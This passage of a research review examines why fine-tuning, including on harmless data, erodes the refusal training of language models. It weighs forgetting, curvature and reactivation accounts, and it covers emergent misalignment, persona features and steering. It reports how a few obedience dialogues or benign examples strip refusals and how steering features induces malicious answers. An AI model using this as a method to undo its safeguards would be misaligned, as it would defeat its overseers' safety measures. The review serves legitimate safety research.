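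The drop may also partly reflect how the researchers estimated the Fisher matrix. They used fixed refusals from the alignment training set instead of answers sampled from the model. In a model that can only refuse or comply, this estimate is proportional to $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the probability of refusing. Raising $p$ from 90% to 99% lowers the estimate a hundredfold, whereas the true Fisher information, $p(1-p)$, falls only ninefold. A decline in $p$ from 99% to 96.7% raises the estimate 11-fold. Both changes could therefore come largely from how well the model fits those particular refusals. But a worse fit alone would not explain why the middle layers continued to flatten, so the location of the rise is more convincing than its size.

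To test whether the late layers were responsible, Guo and colleagues transferred activations from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one, layer by layer, at the point where the answer begins. Transfers at deeper layers restored more of the original preference for refusing, and replacing the final layer's output restored 96.9% of it. A similar figure would be expected for the final layer wherever the damage lay, because that layer's output almost completely determines the next token. When they decoded each layer's activations into words, they found that the signal for refusal still rose through the later layers after fine-tuning, but the signal for compliance rose higher.

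A stronger challenge to the curvature account is that flattening did little to protect the model. If the safety curvature falls a hundredfold and nothing else changes, the same movement should do a hundredth of the damage. Yet even the Llama version with the most extra refusal training answered most harmful requests after fine-tuning on 100 benign examples. One possible reason is that a confident refusal is always locally flat. At a refusal probability of 99.9%, small changes in the underlying score barely affect that probability, but a large enough change still turns the refusal into compliance. This can also give a safety basin a flat floor and a steep edge, so curvature at the starting point is a poor guide to how far the weights can safely move.

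The drift account also depends on the curvature of the fine-tuning loss, since without it there would be no acceleration. Guo and colleagues applied ASAM, a version of sharpness-aware minimization, to that loss. After 100 Alpaca examples, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had an attack success rate of 32.7% with ASAM and 63.6% without it. After 5,000 examples the benefit was gone, with rates of 60.3% with ASAM and 57.9% without it. The early difference fits the idea that curvature steers training toward harmful behavior. But after 100 examples the ASAM model had also kept more general knowledge, scoring 73.3% on MMLU against 69.7%, so ASAM may simply have changed the model less.

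## Ordinary catastrophic forgetting

On the forgetting account, a model learns to refuse late and from relatively little data, and further training that never rewards refusing weakens the behavior, as it would any other skill learned in the same way. Researchers have known since the late 1980s that neural networks lose old skills like this. The aligned weights may therefore have none of the unusual properties that the earlier explanations rely on, such as a short distance to the base model or a few steep directions.

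On this account, fine-tuning moves the model toward whatever behavior fits the new data, with no separate pull toward its pretrained behavior or any other. A skill unrelated to safety should therefore disappear about as quickly as refusal if the model learned it equally late and from equally little data.

### How training on one task damages another

Take refusing as the first task and the user's data as the second. Let $g_s$ be the gradient of the safety loss and $g_u$ the gradient of the user's loss. A small step on the user's task with learning rate $\eta$ changes the safety loss by about $-\eta\,g_u\cdot g_s$. If the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, their dot product is negative and the safety loss rises, which researchers call interference. (At the exact minimum of the safety loss $g_s$ is zero, and the damage starts only once the weights have moved.)

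Suppose a model has two weights, with gradients $g_u=(3,4)$ for the user's task and $g_s=(-2,1)$ for safety. Decreasing the second weight lowers both losses, but decreasing the first lowers the user's loss and raises the safety loss. The dot product is −2, so an ordinary gradient step on the user's task with a learning rate of 0.01 raises the safety loss by 0.02.

Replay mixes some examples from the old task into the new data. With equal weight on both tasks, the step follows the sum of the gradients, (1, 5). Gradient projection instead removes the part of $g_u$ that opposes $g_s$ when their dot product is negative, which leaves (2.2, 4.4).

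| Step | Change in user's loss | Change in safety loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | −0.25 | +0.02 |
| Replay | −0.23 | −0.03 |
| Gradient projection | −0.24 | 0 |

Replay improves safety in this example, whereas projection only prevents harm. That difference matters for interpreting the experiments below.

A third remedy, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), needs no old examples during fine-tuning. It penalizes each weight for moving away from its aligned value $\theta_i^{\text{safe}}$, in proportion to its importance for the old task:

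$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{user}}(\theta)+\sum_i\frac{\lambda}{2}F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{\text{safe}})^2$$

$F_i$ is the weight's entry on the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the loss on the user's task is lowest when two weights each move by 1, its curvature is 1 in both, and $\lambda=1$. If $F_i$ is 100 for the first weight and 0.01 for the second, the first moves by 0.01 and the second by 0.99. But EWC treats each weight separately, so it can miss a sensitive direction that combines many weights.

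How much interference a task causes depends on what the model has to learn. In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned open models on math problems with written-out reasoning, and on a control dataset with the same inputs that only required copying text. The share of harmful requests the models answered rose by 5.27 percentage points with the reasoning data and fell by 0.05 points with the control. Yan and colleagues' explanation is that reasoning and safety compete for the same neurons, which is much the same thing as interference, although they present it as going beyond catastrophic forgetting. The control does not isolate the effect of reasoning, because copying is easy to learn and probably changed the weights less.

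### The remedies applied to safety

Alssum and colleagues tested whether methods from continual learning, which trains a model on one task after another, can preserve refusals. They aligned base versions of Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B using 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests that looked suspicious. They then fine-tuned the models with LoRA on math, programming, or classifying film reviews as positive or negative. The table gives Llama's accuracy on math and its attack success rates averaged over three sets of harmful requests.

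| Method | Attack success, math | Attack success, reviews | Attack success, code | Math accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 6.2% | 46.4% | 24.8% |
| Replay with stored outputs (DER) | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 22.0% |
| Replay with an unlearning step (Refresh) | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 22.0% |
| Gradient projection (A-GEM) | 0.9% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 22.6% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 1.6% | 8.7% | 23.8% |
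| Matching activations on user data (LwF) | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% | 20.4% |
| Merging weights afterwards (MagMax) | 16.0% | 2.2% | 9.3% | 22.8% |

EWC was the least effective method on math, and it also cut the programming score from 20.7% to 8.5%. So penalizing changes to individually important weights both blocked useful learning and failed to prevent harmful changes. LwF used no safety examples during fine-tuning, but it preserved most refusals just by keeping the model's final internal activations on the user's data close to their earlier values. This is easier to understand if refusals and ordinary answers rely on much of the same internal computation.

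When 10% of the math data was harmful, the attack success rate was 76.7% with ordinary fine-tuning, 16.6% with projection and 2.3% with DER. Alssum and colleagues accept that harmful data causes more than forgetting, since it directly contradicts what the model learned before. LwF also seems to keep the attack success rate low at this level, but its rates on all three tasks are identical to those for harmless data, which may be a copying error. At 20% harmful data, its rate on math rose to 55.6%, while DER's was 3.5%.

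DER also made the model more likely to refuse harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. After fine-tuning on the mixture with 10% harmful data, the model refused 14.4% of these requests with DER and 1.3% with ordinary fine-tuning.

Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, asked which safety examples are most useful to replay. They added between 50 and 1,000 of them to 20,000 Alpaca examples and trained Llama-2-7B on the mixture. Refusals of harmful requests worked better than other kinds of safe answer, such as harmless replies to harmful requests. In most comparisons, the best strategy was to choose only such refusals and spread them evenly across categories of harm, which they call behavior-aware sampling. With 150 examples chosen this way, the average harmfulness score was 1.19 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.48 with 150 random safety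 examples and 2.37 with none. With 1,000 examples, the choice hardly mattered, with scores of 0.53 and 0.57.

However, their main experiment may not involve forgetting at all. Pham and colleagues call the model "LLaMA 2 7B", which is the name of the base model, not the chat version. If they did start from the base model, it had no refusal training to forget, and the experiment shows how efficiently a model can learn to refuse. They did also test Llama-3-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Instruct, which are aligned, and their sampling method beat random selection there too. (They advertise a 41% reduction in harmfulness from 0.05% more data, but the matching result appears to use 100 extra examples, or 0.5%.)

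### Preventing forgetting or teaching new refusals

Replay can lower the attack success rate either by preserving the refusals a model already has or by teaching it new ones. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, separated the two effects. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on programming, German summaries and science questions in turn, with 5,000 examples of each. For replay they used 500 safety examples, made up of 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless requests with helpful answers.

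One condition trained the model to produce the answers in the replay examples. Another only penalized it for departing from the original model's scores for each possible next token. A third combined the two. The table gives averages over three task orders.

| Training | Mistral, harmful requests answered | Mistral, harmless requests refused | Llama, harmful requests answered | Llama, harmless requests refused |
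|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Tasks and replayed answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Tasks and matching of original outputs | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Tasks and both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

The harmless requests are deliberately hard to tell from harmful ones, which is why even the original Llama model refused most of them.

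Mistral ended near its original rate of 52.1% when the researchers matched its original outputs, but training on the replayed answers lowered the rate to 1.0% and made the model refuse two-thirds of the harmless requests. Most of that improvement must be new learning, because only preventing forgetting would have left the rate near 52.1%. Alssum and colleagues' version of DER also matches stored outputs, so it is better evidence of retention than ordinary replay would be.

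The new refusals may also work differently inside the model. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado computed a "refusal direction", the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests, and removed it while the model was answering. In Llama, this eliminated 71% of refusals after output matching but only 6% after training on replayed answers. They looked for the direction in only one layer, so the refusals after replay might depend on a different layer or direction.

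Even the success of a pure retention method would not show that forgetting is the cause. If the reactivation account is right, output matching preserves the suppression of pretrained behavior just as it would preserve a learned skill. In the two-weight example, the arithmetic of replay, projection and EWC is the same whether the first weight stores a tendency to refuse or suppresses an older tendency to comply. The remedies work by opposing changes that damage safety, and fine-tuning makes such changes under all four explanations.

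### Whether safety fades faster than other late skills

Further training can erase other skills learned late in training just as abruptly as refusals, so rapid loss alone does not set refusals apart. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, pretrained a small model on facts about 100,000 invented people and then trained it for 62,500 steps to answer questions about them. When they began teaching it facts about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. The math skill that Sabbaghi and colleagues taught a Qwen model also dropped steeply after the model was trained on programming.

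Testing whether safety is more fragile than other skills requires teaching them all at the same stage with the same amount of data. Some studies track several abilities through the same fine-tuning, and *Retaining by Doing* includes two safety tests alongside tests of math, knowledge and instruction following. But the models' developers had taught those abilities at different stages and with very different amounts of data.

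The closest controlled comparison is by Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*. They trained the Llama-2-7B base model on a safety task and a capability task, in both orders, using 2,261 examples of each. The capability tasks were school science and two sets of commonsense questions. The safety tasks were recognizing toxic statements, answering questions without relying on stereotypes (a test called BBQ), and responding well to criticism of an unsafe remark. In all nine pairings, accuracy on the first task fell more when that was the safety task. The average losses, calculated from the published results, were 17.9 percentage points for safety tasks and 3.8 for capability tasks.

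Part of that gap comes from how much accuracy there was to lose. On one of the commonsense sets, the model answered only 61% of the yes-or-no questions correctly before training on another task. After training on toxicity, it lost 9 of the 11 points it had above guessing. In the opposite order, it lost 38 of its 41 points above guessing on toxicity, only a slightly larger share. When the researchers paired the same commonsense questions with BBQ, the model lost about two-thirds of its margin over guessing on commonsense and only about a fifth on BBQ. The other two capability tasks do support the claim that safety fades faster.

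These capability tasks also aren't really late skills, since pretraining had presumably taught the model most of the science and common sense it needed, and fine-tuning mainly had to teach the answer format. None of the safety tasks involves refusing a request. Ung and colleagues suggest that curvature explains the difference, because the two safety tasks that the model forgot most had the sharpest minima, and curvature accounted for 85% of the variation in forgetting. If so, the loss of safety training would be an extreme case of ordinary forgetting and would need no separate mechanism.

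Models seem to learn short, repetitive refusals easily because of their form rather than their content. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer harmful requests with either a fixed refusal or an unrelated fixed sentence. It learned both almost perfectly within about 100 steps, even for requests it had not seen in training. In a separate measurement on Llama-3-8B, the initial gradients for a fixed refusal and an arbitrary string were of similar size (58.6 and 54.4), compared with 7.3 for safe answers written for each request.

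Zhang and colleagues also compared how well models retain different kinds of safe answer after further training on harmless data. In three pairings of a model with a safety dataset, the models that had learned what they call hard refusals kept 50%, 18% and 35% of their safe answers. Those that had learned request-specific answers kept 58%, 33% and 61%. These shares are calculated from the published rates of harmful answers. The researchers note that the answers differ in length as well as in how closely they fit the request, so the measurements cannot show which property helps.

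There seems to be no published experiment that compares how quickly a model forgets refusals with how quickly it forgets an equally formulaic habit unrelated to safety. One could train a model to give the same apology to every cooking question, using as many examples as for refusals and mixing the two sets. If further training on Alpaca removed both habits at the same rate, ordinary forgetting would suffice to explain the loss. If the refusals went first, some property of harmful requests would have to explain the difference, and pretrained compliance would be an obvious candidate.

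### Whether anything is erased

A behavior can disappear because training overwrote the weights that produced it, or because those weights are intact but no longer determine the answer. Suppose a model assigns refusal scores of 3, 2 and 4 to three kinds of harmful request, and refuses whenever the score is above zero. If fine-tuning lowers every score by 5, the model stops refusing all three, but it still ranks them in the same order, and adding 5 to every score restores the original scores and the refusals. If fine-tuning changes each score by a different amount, adding the same number to every score can't restore the original scores.

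Zheng and colleagues call recoverable forgetting "spurious forgetting". They repeated Qi and colleagues' experiment by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten obedience dialogues, and the model's safety score on AdvBench fell from 100% to zero. Training it on ten refusals then brought the score back to about 99%. They argue that so little training could not have restored safety if the model had really lost it.

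That inference needs a comparison with a model that never learned to refuse, because fixed refusals are so easy to learn that training on ten of them might have a large effect on any model. A later section covers whether models relearn safety faster than they first learned it.

Zheng and colleagues had a better test of whether the model had forgotten the facts about the invented people. After accuracy had collapsed, they retrained the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half, which concerned facts that were not in the retraining data. It answered nearly 100% of them correctly when retrained from points in the first 150 steps of the new task, and 96% when retrained from the end. It must therefore have kept the facts but lost the habit of using them to answer questions. Refusing is more like that habit than like the facts. By analogy, an aligned model might still recognize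 harmful requests after fine-tuning but no longer tend to refuse them.

*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye et al., 2026) explains how a model can lose access to many facts at once. In the paper's simplified network, each fact's input has one part shared by all facts and one part unique to it. When training pushes the answers for new facts in a common direction, the shared part causes the internal representations of all the old facts to move together. These representations keep their positions relative to one another, but the model now gives answers typical of the new data.

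The network also rescales each representation to a fixed length, as language models do, so a large common shift shrinks the part that distinguishes one fact from another. Once the network has learned the new facts individually, that shrinkage makes its answers about them worse, and training reverses the shift. Recall of the old facts therefore collapses and then partly recovers, although the training data never include them again. Meanwhile, smaller changes specific to each fact accumulate, and they slowly and permanently reduce recall of the old facts.

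Palit and colleagues saw the same sequence in a language model trained on invented biographies, and the collapse disappeared when they subtracted the common shift. In a pretrained model, removing a single direction from each weight update brought back old facts. These interventions are stronger evidence than retraining because they give the model no examples of the behavior that returns. But when the new answers were spread over the whole vocabulary, recall declined slowly and steadily, as in ordinary forgetting.

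They did not study refusals, but a common shift seems plausible there because chat requests share a format and nearly all the answers in a harmless dataset begin by complying. A common shift would also fit Guo and colleagues' finding that a signal for refusal survives fine-tuning but a stronger signal for compliance outweighs it. If a common shift causes the loss of refusals, subtracting it from the model's activations should restore refusals to many kinds of harmful request without any safety training.

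Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, conclude that fine-tuning does not erase safety behavior. They computed the loss of three aligned models on each of 330 harmful examples before and after fine-tuning on Dolly. The correlation between the two sets of losses was 0.85 to 0.99, so the examples that were hardest to predict before fine-tuning were generally still the hardest afterward. On five other kinds of data, the correlation ranged from −0.47 to 0.86.

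This does not show that the refusals were intact, because a shift that affects all the examples equally leaves the correlation unchanged. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation was 0.995 even though the share of AdvBench requests that the model answered harmfully had risen from 1.4% to 25.5%.

Their repair method provides better evidence. It raises the model's loss on harmful examples while avoiding changes that would hurt performance on the user's task, and it reduced Llama's harmful responses from 25.5% to 3.0%. The method does not train on refusals, so if the model began refusing again, it must have kept some ability to do so. But the score measures only harmful answers, which a model can avoid without refusing. The method also shrinks the LoRA weights slightly at each step, and setting them to zero would restore the original aligned model. Some of the recovery may therefore come from undoing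 the fine-tuning, but probably not most of it, because the repair raised the loss on the Dolly test set only from 1.2 to 1.3, compared with 1.9 before fine-tuning.

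## The rival explanation: reactivation of behavior learned in pretraining

If refusals can survive fine-tuning in some hidden form, harmful behavior may survive alignment in the same way. The reactivation account starts from this idea. In its weak version, the behavior learned in pretraining is still in the aligned model's weights. The strong version adds that further training tends to bring that behavior back, even when the new data are unrelated to it.

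The weak version could be true without the strong one. A model that can still write insults won't necessarily start writing them after training on recipes. Retaining the ability would explain why a few harmful examples are enough to bring a behavior back, but not why harmless examples do it too.

### Toxic language after preference training

The classic evidence for retention comes from GPT-2 medium, a 2019 model with 355 million weights. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) examined the model's internals before and after training it to avoid toxic language.

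The model represents each token as a list of numbers, $x$, which every layer adds to. Each neuron in a layer compares $x$ with its own key vector $k_i$ and, if they match, adds a multiple of its value vector $v_i$. The layer's total contribution is

$$\sum_i \sigma(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

where $\sigma$ is close to zero for negative inputs. Lee and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate toxic from harmless comments using these internal numbers, then picked out the neurons whose value vectors pointed most nearly in the classifier's toxic direction. These vectors made swear words and insults more likely. Subtracting just one of them lowered the model's toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.305.

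They then applied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of texts to favor one over the other. The toxicity score fell to 0.208, but the toxic value vectors barely changed. Small changes spread over earlier layers had shifted $x$ so that it matched the toxic neurons' keys less well, which made those neurons respond less. When they enlarged the key vectors of only seven toxic neurons, toxicity rose to 0.458, and the model still predicted ordinary text as well as before. They concluded that DPO had bypassed the toxic components instead of removing them.

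The aligned model still had the means to produce toxic text. The near-perfect return to the original score is less impressive, since the same edit would presumably have made the original GPT-2 more toxic too. The edit also did not reverse what DPO had done. By the formula above, which leaves out bias terms, enlarging a key only strengthens neurons that still respond and cannot turn a mismatch into a match.

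Later work found that the toxic neurons matter much less than this suggests. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, repeated the analysis on four models. In each model before DPO, they set the activity of the 256 most toxic neurons to their average level after DPO and changed nothing else. The table gives toxicity scores.

| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | Toxic neurons changed | Four neuron groups changed |
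|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The toxic neurons accounted for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 but only 2.5% in Gemma and 3% in Llama. DPO slightly shifted the activity of nearly all neurons. A little over half of them then contributed less to toxicity and the rest contributed more, so toxicity fell overall. The last column shows the results when Yang and colleagues copied only the shifts that reduced toxicity, which they sorted into four groups. This sometimes worked better than DPO, probably because it left out the shifts that increased toxicity.

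This corrects the account of how DPO suppresses toxicity, but the finding that the toxic vectors survive still holds, since value vectors barely changed in any of the four models. It also suggests that reactivation is less simple than turning the toxic neurons back on. If lower toxicity is the net result of many small, opposing shifts, further training could upset the balance in many ways without acting specifically on those neurons. Both studies edited activity or weights by hand, so neither shows that fine-tuning restores toxicity in the same way, and neither examined refusals.

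### A changed inference about the task

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behavior by changing which skills it applies, without changing the skills themselves. *How Does Fine-Tuning Affect Your Model?* (2023) examined small models trained on artificial tasks and found that fine-tuning rarely altered their underlying capabilities and mostly added a thin "wrapper" in the late layers. Lee and colleagues found that the changes were spread across the whole network, and suspect that the difference comes from DPO's built-in penalty for departing from the original model.

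Kotha and colleagues (2024) describe forgetting as a change in which task the model infers from a prompt. A simple calculation shows why this could happen quickly. Suppose an aligned model responds to a harmful request as a cautious assistant 99% of the time and as an obedient one 1% of the time. If the cautious assistant complies with 1% of harmful requests and the obedient one with 90%, the model complies with about 2%.

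Suppose the model is given ten examples, each twice as likely to come from the obedient assistant as from the cautious one. By Bayes' rule, the odds shift by a factor of $2^{10}$, or 1,024, from 99 to 1 against the obedient assistant to about 10 to 1 in favor. The model now complies with about 82% of harmful requests, although neither assistant has changed. Gradient descent is not Bayes' rule, but the calculation shows how ten examples could affect thousands of different requests if all of them depend on one shared quantity. Such a quantity would also explain why ten dialogues that showed an obedient assistant but had no toxic content removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals.

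However, the obedient assistant in this example need not come from pretraining. A base model continues text, and often doesn't answer requests. During alignment, developers teach models to answer requests helpfully as well as to refuse. A fine-tuned model that gives a well-organized answer to a harmful request may be combining harmful knowledge from pretraining with helpfulness from alignment. Fine-tuning would then still have restored something suppressed, but not the base model's behavior.

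### Persona features

Some of the most detailed evidence for a role of pretraining comes from a related failure called emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on one kind of bad answer, such as code with hidden security flaws, can make a model malicious on unrelated subjects. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of incorrect advice about a single subject, such as health or law. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car-maintenance advice first suggested robbing a bank.

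Wang and colleagues compared the model's activations before and after fine-tuning using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into a few features from a large dictionary, in this case one of 2.1 million. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the activations, and researchers interpret it by looking at the texts that activate it most. They took the 1,000 features that had become more active and steered the model with each one by adding its direction to the activations while the model generated text.

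Several of the ten features with the strongest effect were connected with sarcasm. The most powerful one, called the "toxic persona", was active in pretraining text mainly on the speech of morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers. It became noticeably more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, even though models trained on that mix gave no misaligned answers in the researchers' tests.

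Wang and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, including bad ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a bad character because doing so makes the training answers more probable, and this strengthens the character's other habits too. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* reports that a direction taken from one misaligned model also removed misalignment from others fine-tuned on different data. This fits the explanation well, since one would expect it if the different runs drew on something the model already contained.

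Another experiment by Wang and colleagues fits less well with the idea that fine-tuning removes a suppression. They repeated the fine-tuning on a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, so the misalignment did not depend on removing safety training. But when they used reinforcement learning on o3-mini, the version without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the ordinary one, so safety training does seem to hold the behavior back in some settings.

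Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, extended the work to four open models with 7 to 27 billion weights. After fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, the models gave misaligned answers to between 17% and 35% of open-ended questions. Steering the original Gemma 3 27B with a single feature raised its rate of misaligned answers to 62%, higher than in any of the fine-tuning runs, while steering with randomly chosen features had almost no effect. But the features that fine-tuning strengthened most were not the ones that changed behavior most when used for steering, so a feature that can produce misalignment may not be how fine-tuning produced it.

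Fine-tuning had also weakened features connected with refusals and the model's identity as an assistant. Strengthening one such feature in the misaligned Llama model lowered its misalignment rate on the medical version from 22.9% to 1.7%. A stronger bad character and a weaker assistant both seem to contribute to the misalignment.

Vetter and colleagues then asked what kind of pretraining text these features come from. Among a million web documents, those that activated the features most were often about villains, domination and abuse. Training on these documents did not bring out the persona, as it should have if resemblance to pretraining text were enough to reactivate it. When they turned such documents into answers with the original wording largely intact, at most 4.6% of a model's responses became misaligned, and in that case almost a third were incoherent. Question-and-answer pairs that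 GPT-4o-mini wrote on the same themes raised the rate to as much as 10.8%, with little incoherence. In Gemma 3 27B, the rate reached 10.4% with such pairs, compared with 4.0% for pairs based on random documents.

They suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the assistant role rather than creating a new one, which would explain why the format matters so much. But they show only a correlation with pretraining. The pretraining data are secret, so they used a public collection instead, and they did not test whether removing such documents would prevent the features from forming.

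The method also favors the reactivation account. Wang and colleagues trained their autoencoder on pretraining text because they expected the important features to form there, but an autoencoder trained this way is unlikely to capture features that fine-tuning creates. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that comparing models this way only reveals changes to existing features. Successful steering shows that the original model could already produce the behavior, but it doesn't rule out that fine-tuning also added something new.

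Persona features also do not explain how harmless data weaken refusals. Training on correct advice caused almost no misalignment in either study. The tests measured malicious answers to mostly innocent questions, which is a different failure from politely answering a harmful request.

### The elasticity theorem

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) make the main theoretical argument for the strong claim in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They call the tendency to return to pretrained behavior "elasticity" and derive it from the equivalence between prediction and data compression.

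A good code stores a token in about $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability the model assigned to it. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and a token with probability 1/8 takes three. A model that predicts text better can therefore compress it further. The compression rate is the compressed length divided by the original length, and training that lowers the loss also lowers this rate.

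Ji and colleagues represent a dataset as a tree of possible texts in which each branch has a probability. A model of limited size captures only the top levels of the tree. They treat training on several datasets as compressing all of them together, so that the probability of each branch is an average weighted by the datasets' sizes:

$$p=\frac{\sum_i |\mathcal D_i|\,p_i}{\sum_i |\mathcal D_i|}$$

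Let $\mathcal D_1$ be the pretraining data, $\mathcal D_2$ the much smaller alignment data and $\mathcal D_3$ a still smaller fine-tuning set. The theorem assumes that the probabilities follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few texts are very common and most are rare. If $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are normalized compression rates for the first two datasets, then as $\mathcal D_3$ grows,

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl}=\Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right),\qquad k=\frac{|\mathcal D_1|}{|\mathcal D_2|},\quad l=\frac{|\mathcal D_3|}{|\mathcal D_2|}$$

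where $\Theta$ means "proportional to, within constant factors". If there is a thousand times as much pretraining data as alignment data, the model's fit to the alignment data gets worse about a thousand times as fast. (The published definition subtracts the compression rate from a constant, which would make a higher normalized rate better, but Ji and colleagues treat it as worse. This looks like a sign error.)

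They compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both, and each stretches in inverse proportion to its stiffness, so the weaker spring stretches more. Stiffness represents the size of a dataset, and stretch represents the change in KL divergence between the model and that dataset.

The main objection is that models train on these datasets one after another, not together. A shorter argument, which is not Ji and colleagues' proof, shows why the order matters. Suppose training had minimized the combined loss $|\mathcal D_1|L_1+|\mathcal D_2|L_2$. The combined slope is zero at the minimum, so for any small movement of the weights

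$$|\mathcal D_1|\,\Delta L_1+|\mathcal D_2|\,\Delta L_2\approx 0$$

If the pretraining dataset is 1,000 times larger than the alignment dataset, a movement that raises the alignment loss by 0.1 lowers the pretraining loss by only 0.0001. This is the theorem's inverse relation to dataset size, except that in the theorem both fits get worse, while here one loss rises and the other falls. But the losses balance this way only at a minimum of the combined loss. Once alignment begins, the pretraining data usually no longer contribute to the gradient, and their quantity matters only through its effect on the weights that pretraining produced.

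Even at the combined minimum, the relation would describe sensitivity rather than a pull on the weights. The opposite movement would lower the alignment loss by 0.1, so the fine-tuning data must still determine which way the weights move. The spring comparison obscures this because a stretched spring contracts when released, whereas a model's weights stay where they are when training stops.

Joint compression also describes aligned models poorly. Suppose the pretraining data contain 9,900 continuations of harmful requests, 90% of them compliant, and the alignment data contain 100 refusals. A model that compressed them together would comply 89% of the time, barely less than without alignment. Real aligned models refuse most such requests. The chat format might distinguish alignment data from web text, but then the web text would have little influence on chat answers and could hardly pull them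 back toward compliance.

Ji and colleagues simply state that one can treat successive training stages as joint compression. They list the assumed Pareto distribution and the lack of tests over the full course of pretraining and alignment as limitations, but not this step. The theorem might still be roughly right if pretraining leaves lasting structure in the weights, but that needs to be tested experimentally.

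### Resistance and rebound

They tested for two effects. The first, resistance, means that a pretrained model is harder to move away from its original behavior than back toward it. They fine-tuned Llama models with 7 to 13 billion weights and saved three versions of each along the way. They then trained earlier versions on answers from later ones (forward) and later versions on answers from earlier ones (backward). The loss was lower for backward training in all 27 comparisons, though by as little as 0.0002 and at most about 0.1.

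The results are strikingly consistent, but the two directions used different answers as training data. The loss depends on both how easily the model changes and how predictable the text is. If the earlier versions wrote more predictable answers, backward training would have a lower loss even if the model had no tendency to return to the base model. The later version had also been trained more and had already passed through the earlier state.

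Rebound means that a model trained further in one direction falls back faster when later training opposes it. Ji and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. They repeated the experiment with positive film reviews followed by negative ones. Models that had seen more safe or positive examples had better scores before the opposing training, but their scores dropped faster during it and ended up worse. The decline then leveled off, which the researchers attribute to the models nearing their pretrained behavior.

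We would expect a faster drop and a plateau in almost any case, because a model that starts further from the behavior in its new data has more to change, and its progress slows as it gets closer. The new data here were unsafe, so the models could have been moving toward the behavior in that data rather than back toward that of their base models. It is harder to explain why the models with more safe training ended up less safe than the others. Training on thousands of positive reviews may also teach a model to write reviews, which would make negative reviews easier to learn. A test that starts from a model trained to misbehave can separate these possibilities better, because the base model is then safer than the trained one.

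Rebound also grew with model size and with the amount of pretraining. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights, the larger ones declined faster at first and more slowly afterward. TinyLlama, a small open model, showed the same pattern as its pretraining increased from 2 to 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens.

The TinyLlama experiment is the more relevant of the two because the theorem is about dataset size. If the inverse relation held exactly, increasing the pretraining data from 2 to 3 trillion tokens should make the model's fit to the alignment data worsen 1.5 times as fast relative to its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues report a change in the expected direction but do not test whether it is proportional. Model size is less informative because larger models often learn faster from any data, including unsafe examples. On harmless math data, Sabbaghi and colleagues found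 that larger models kept more of their safety for a given change in outputs, which is hard to reconcile with a general pull toward pretrained behavior that strengthens with model size.

### Whether the outputs move back

A more direct test is to measure whether fine-tuning on harmless data brings a model closer to its base model. Bach and colleagues did this for the outputs of the models in their Dolly experiment. They had fine-tuned each model on the examples with the largest gradients, on those with medium-sized gradients, or on a random selection.

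| Model | Examples | KL divergence, base | KL divergence, aligned | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Largest gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 | 18.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Random | 0.15 | 0.23 | 12.7% |
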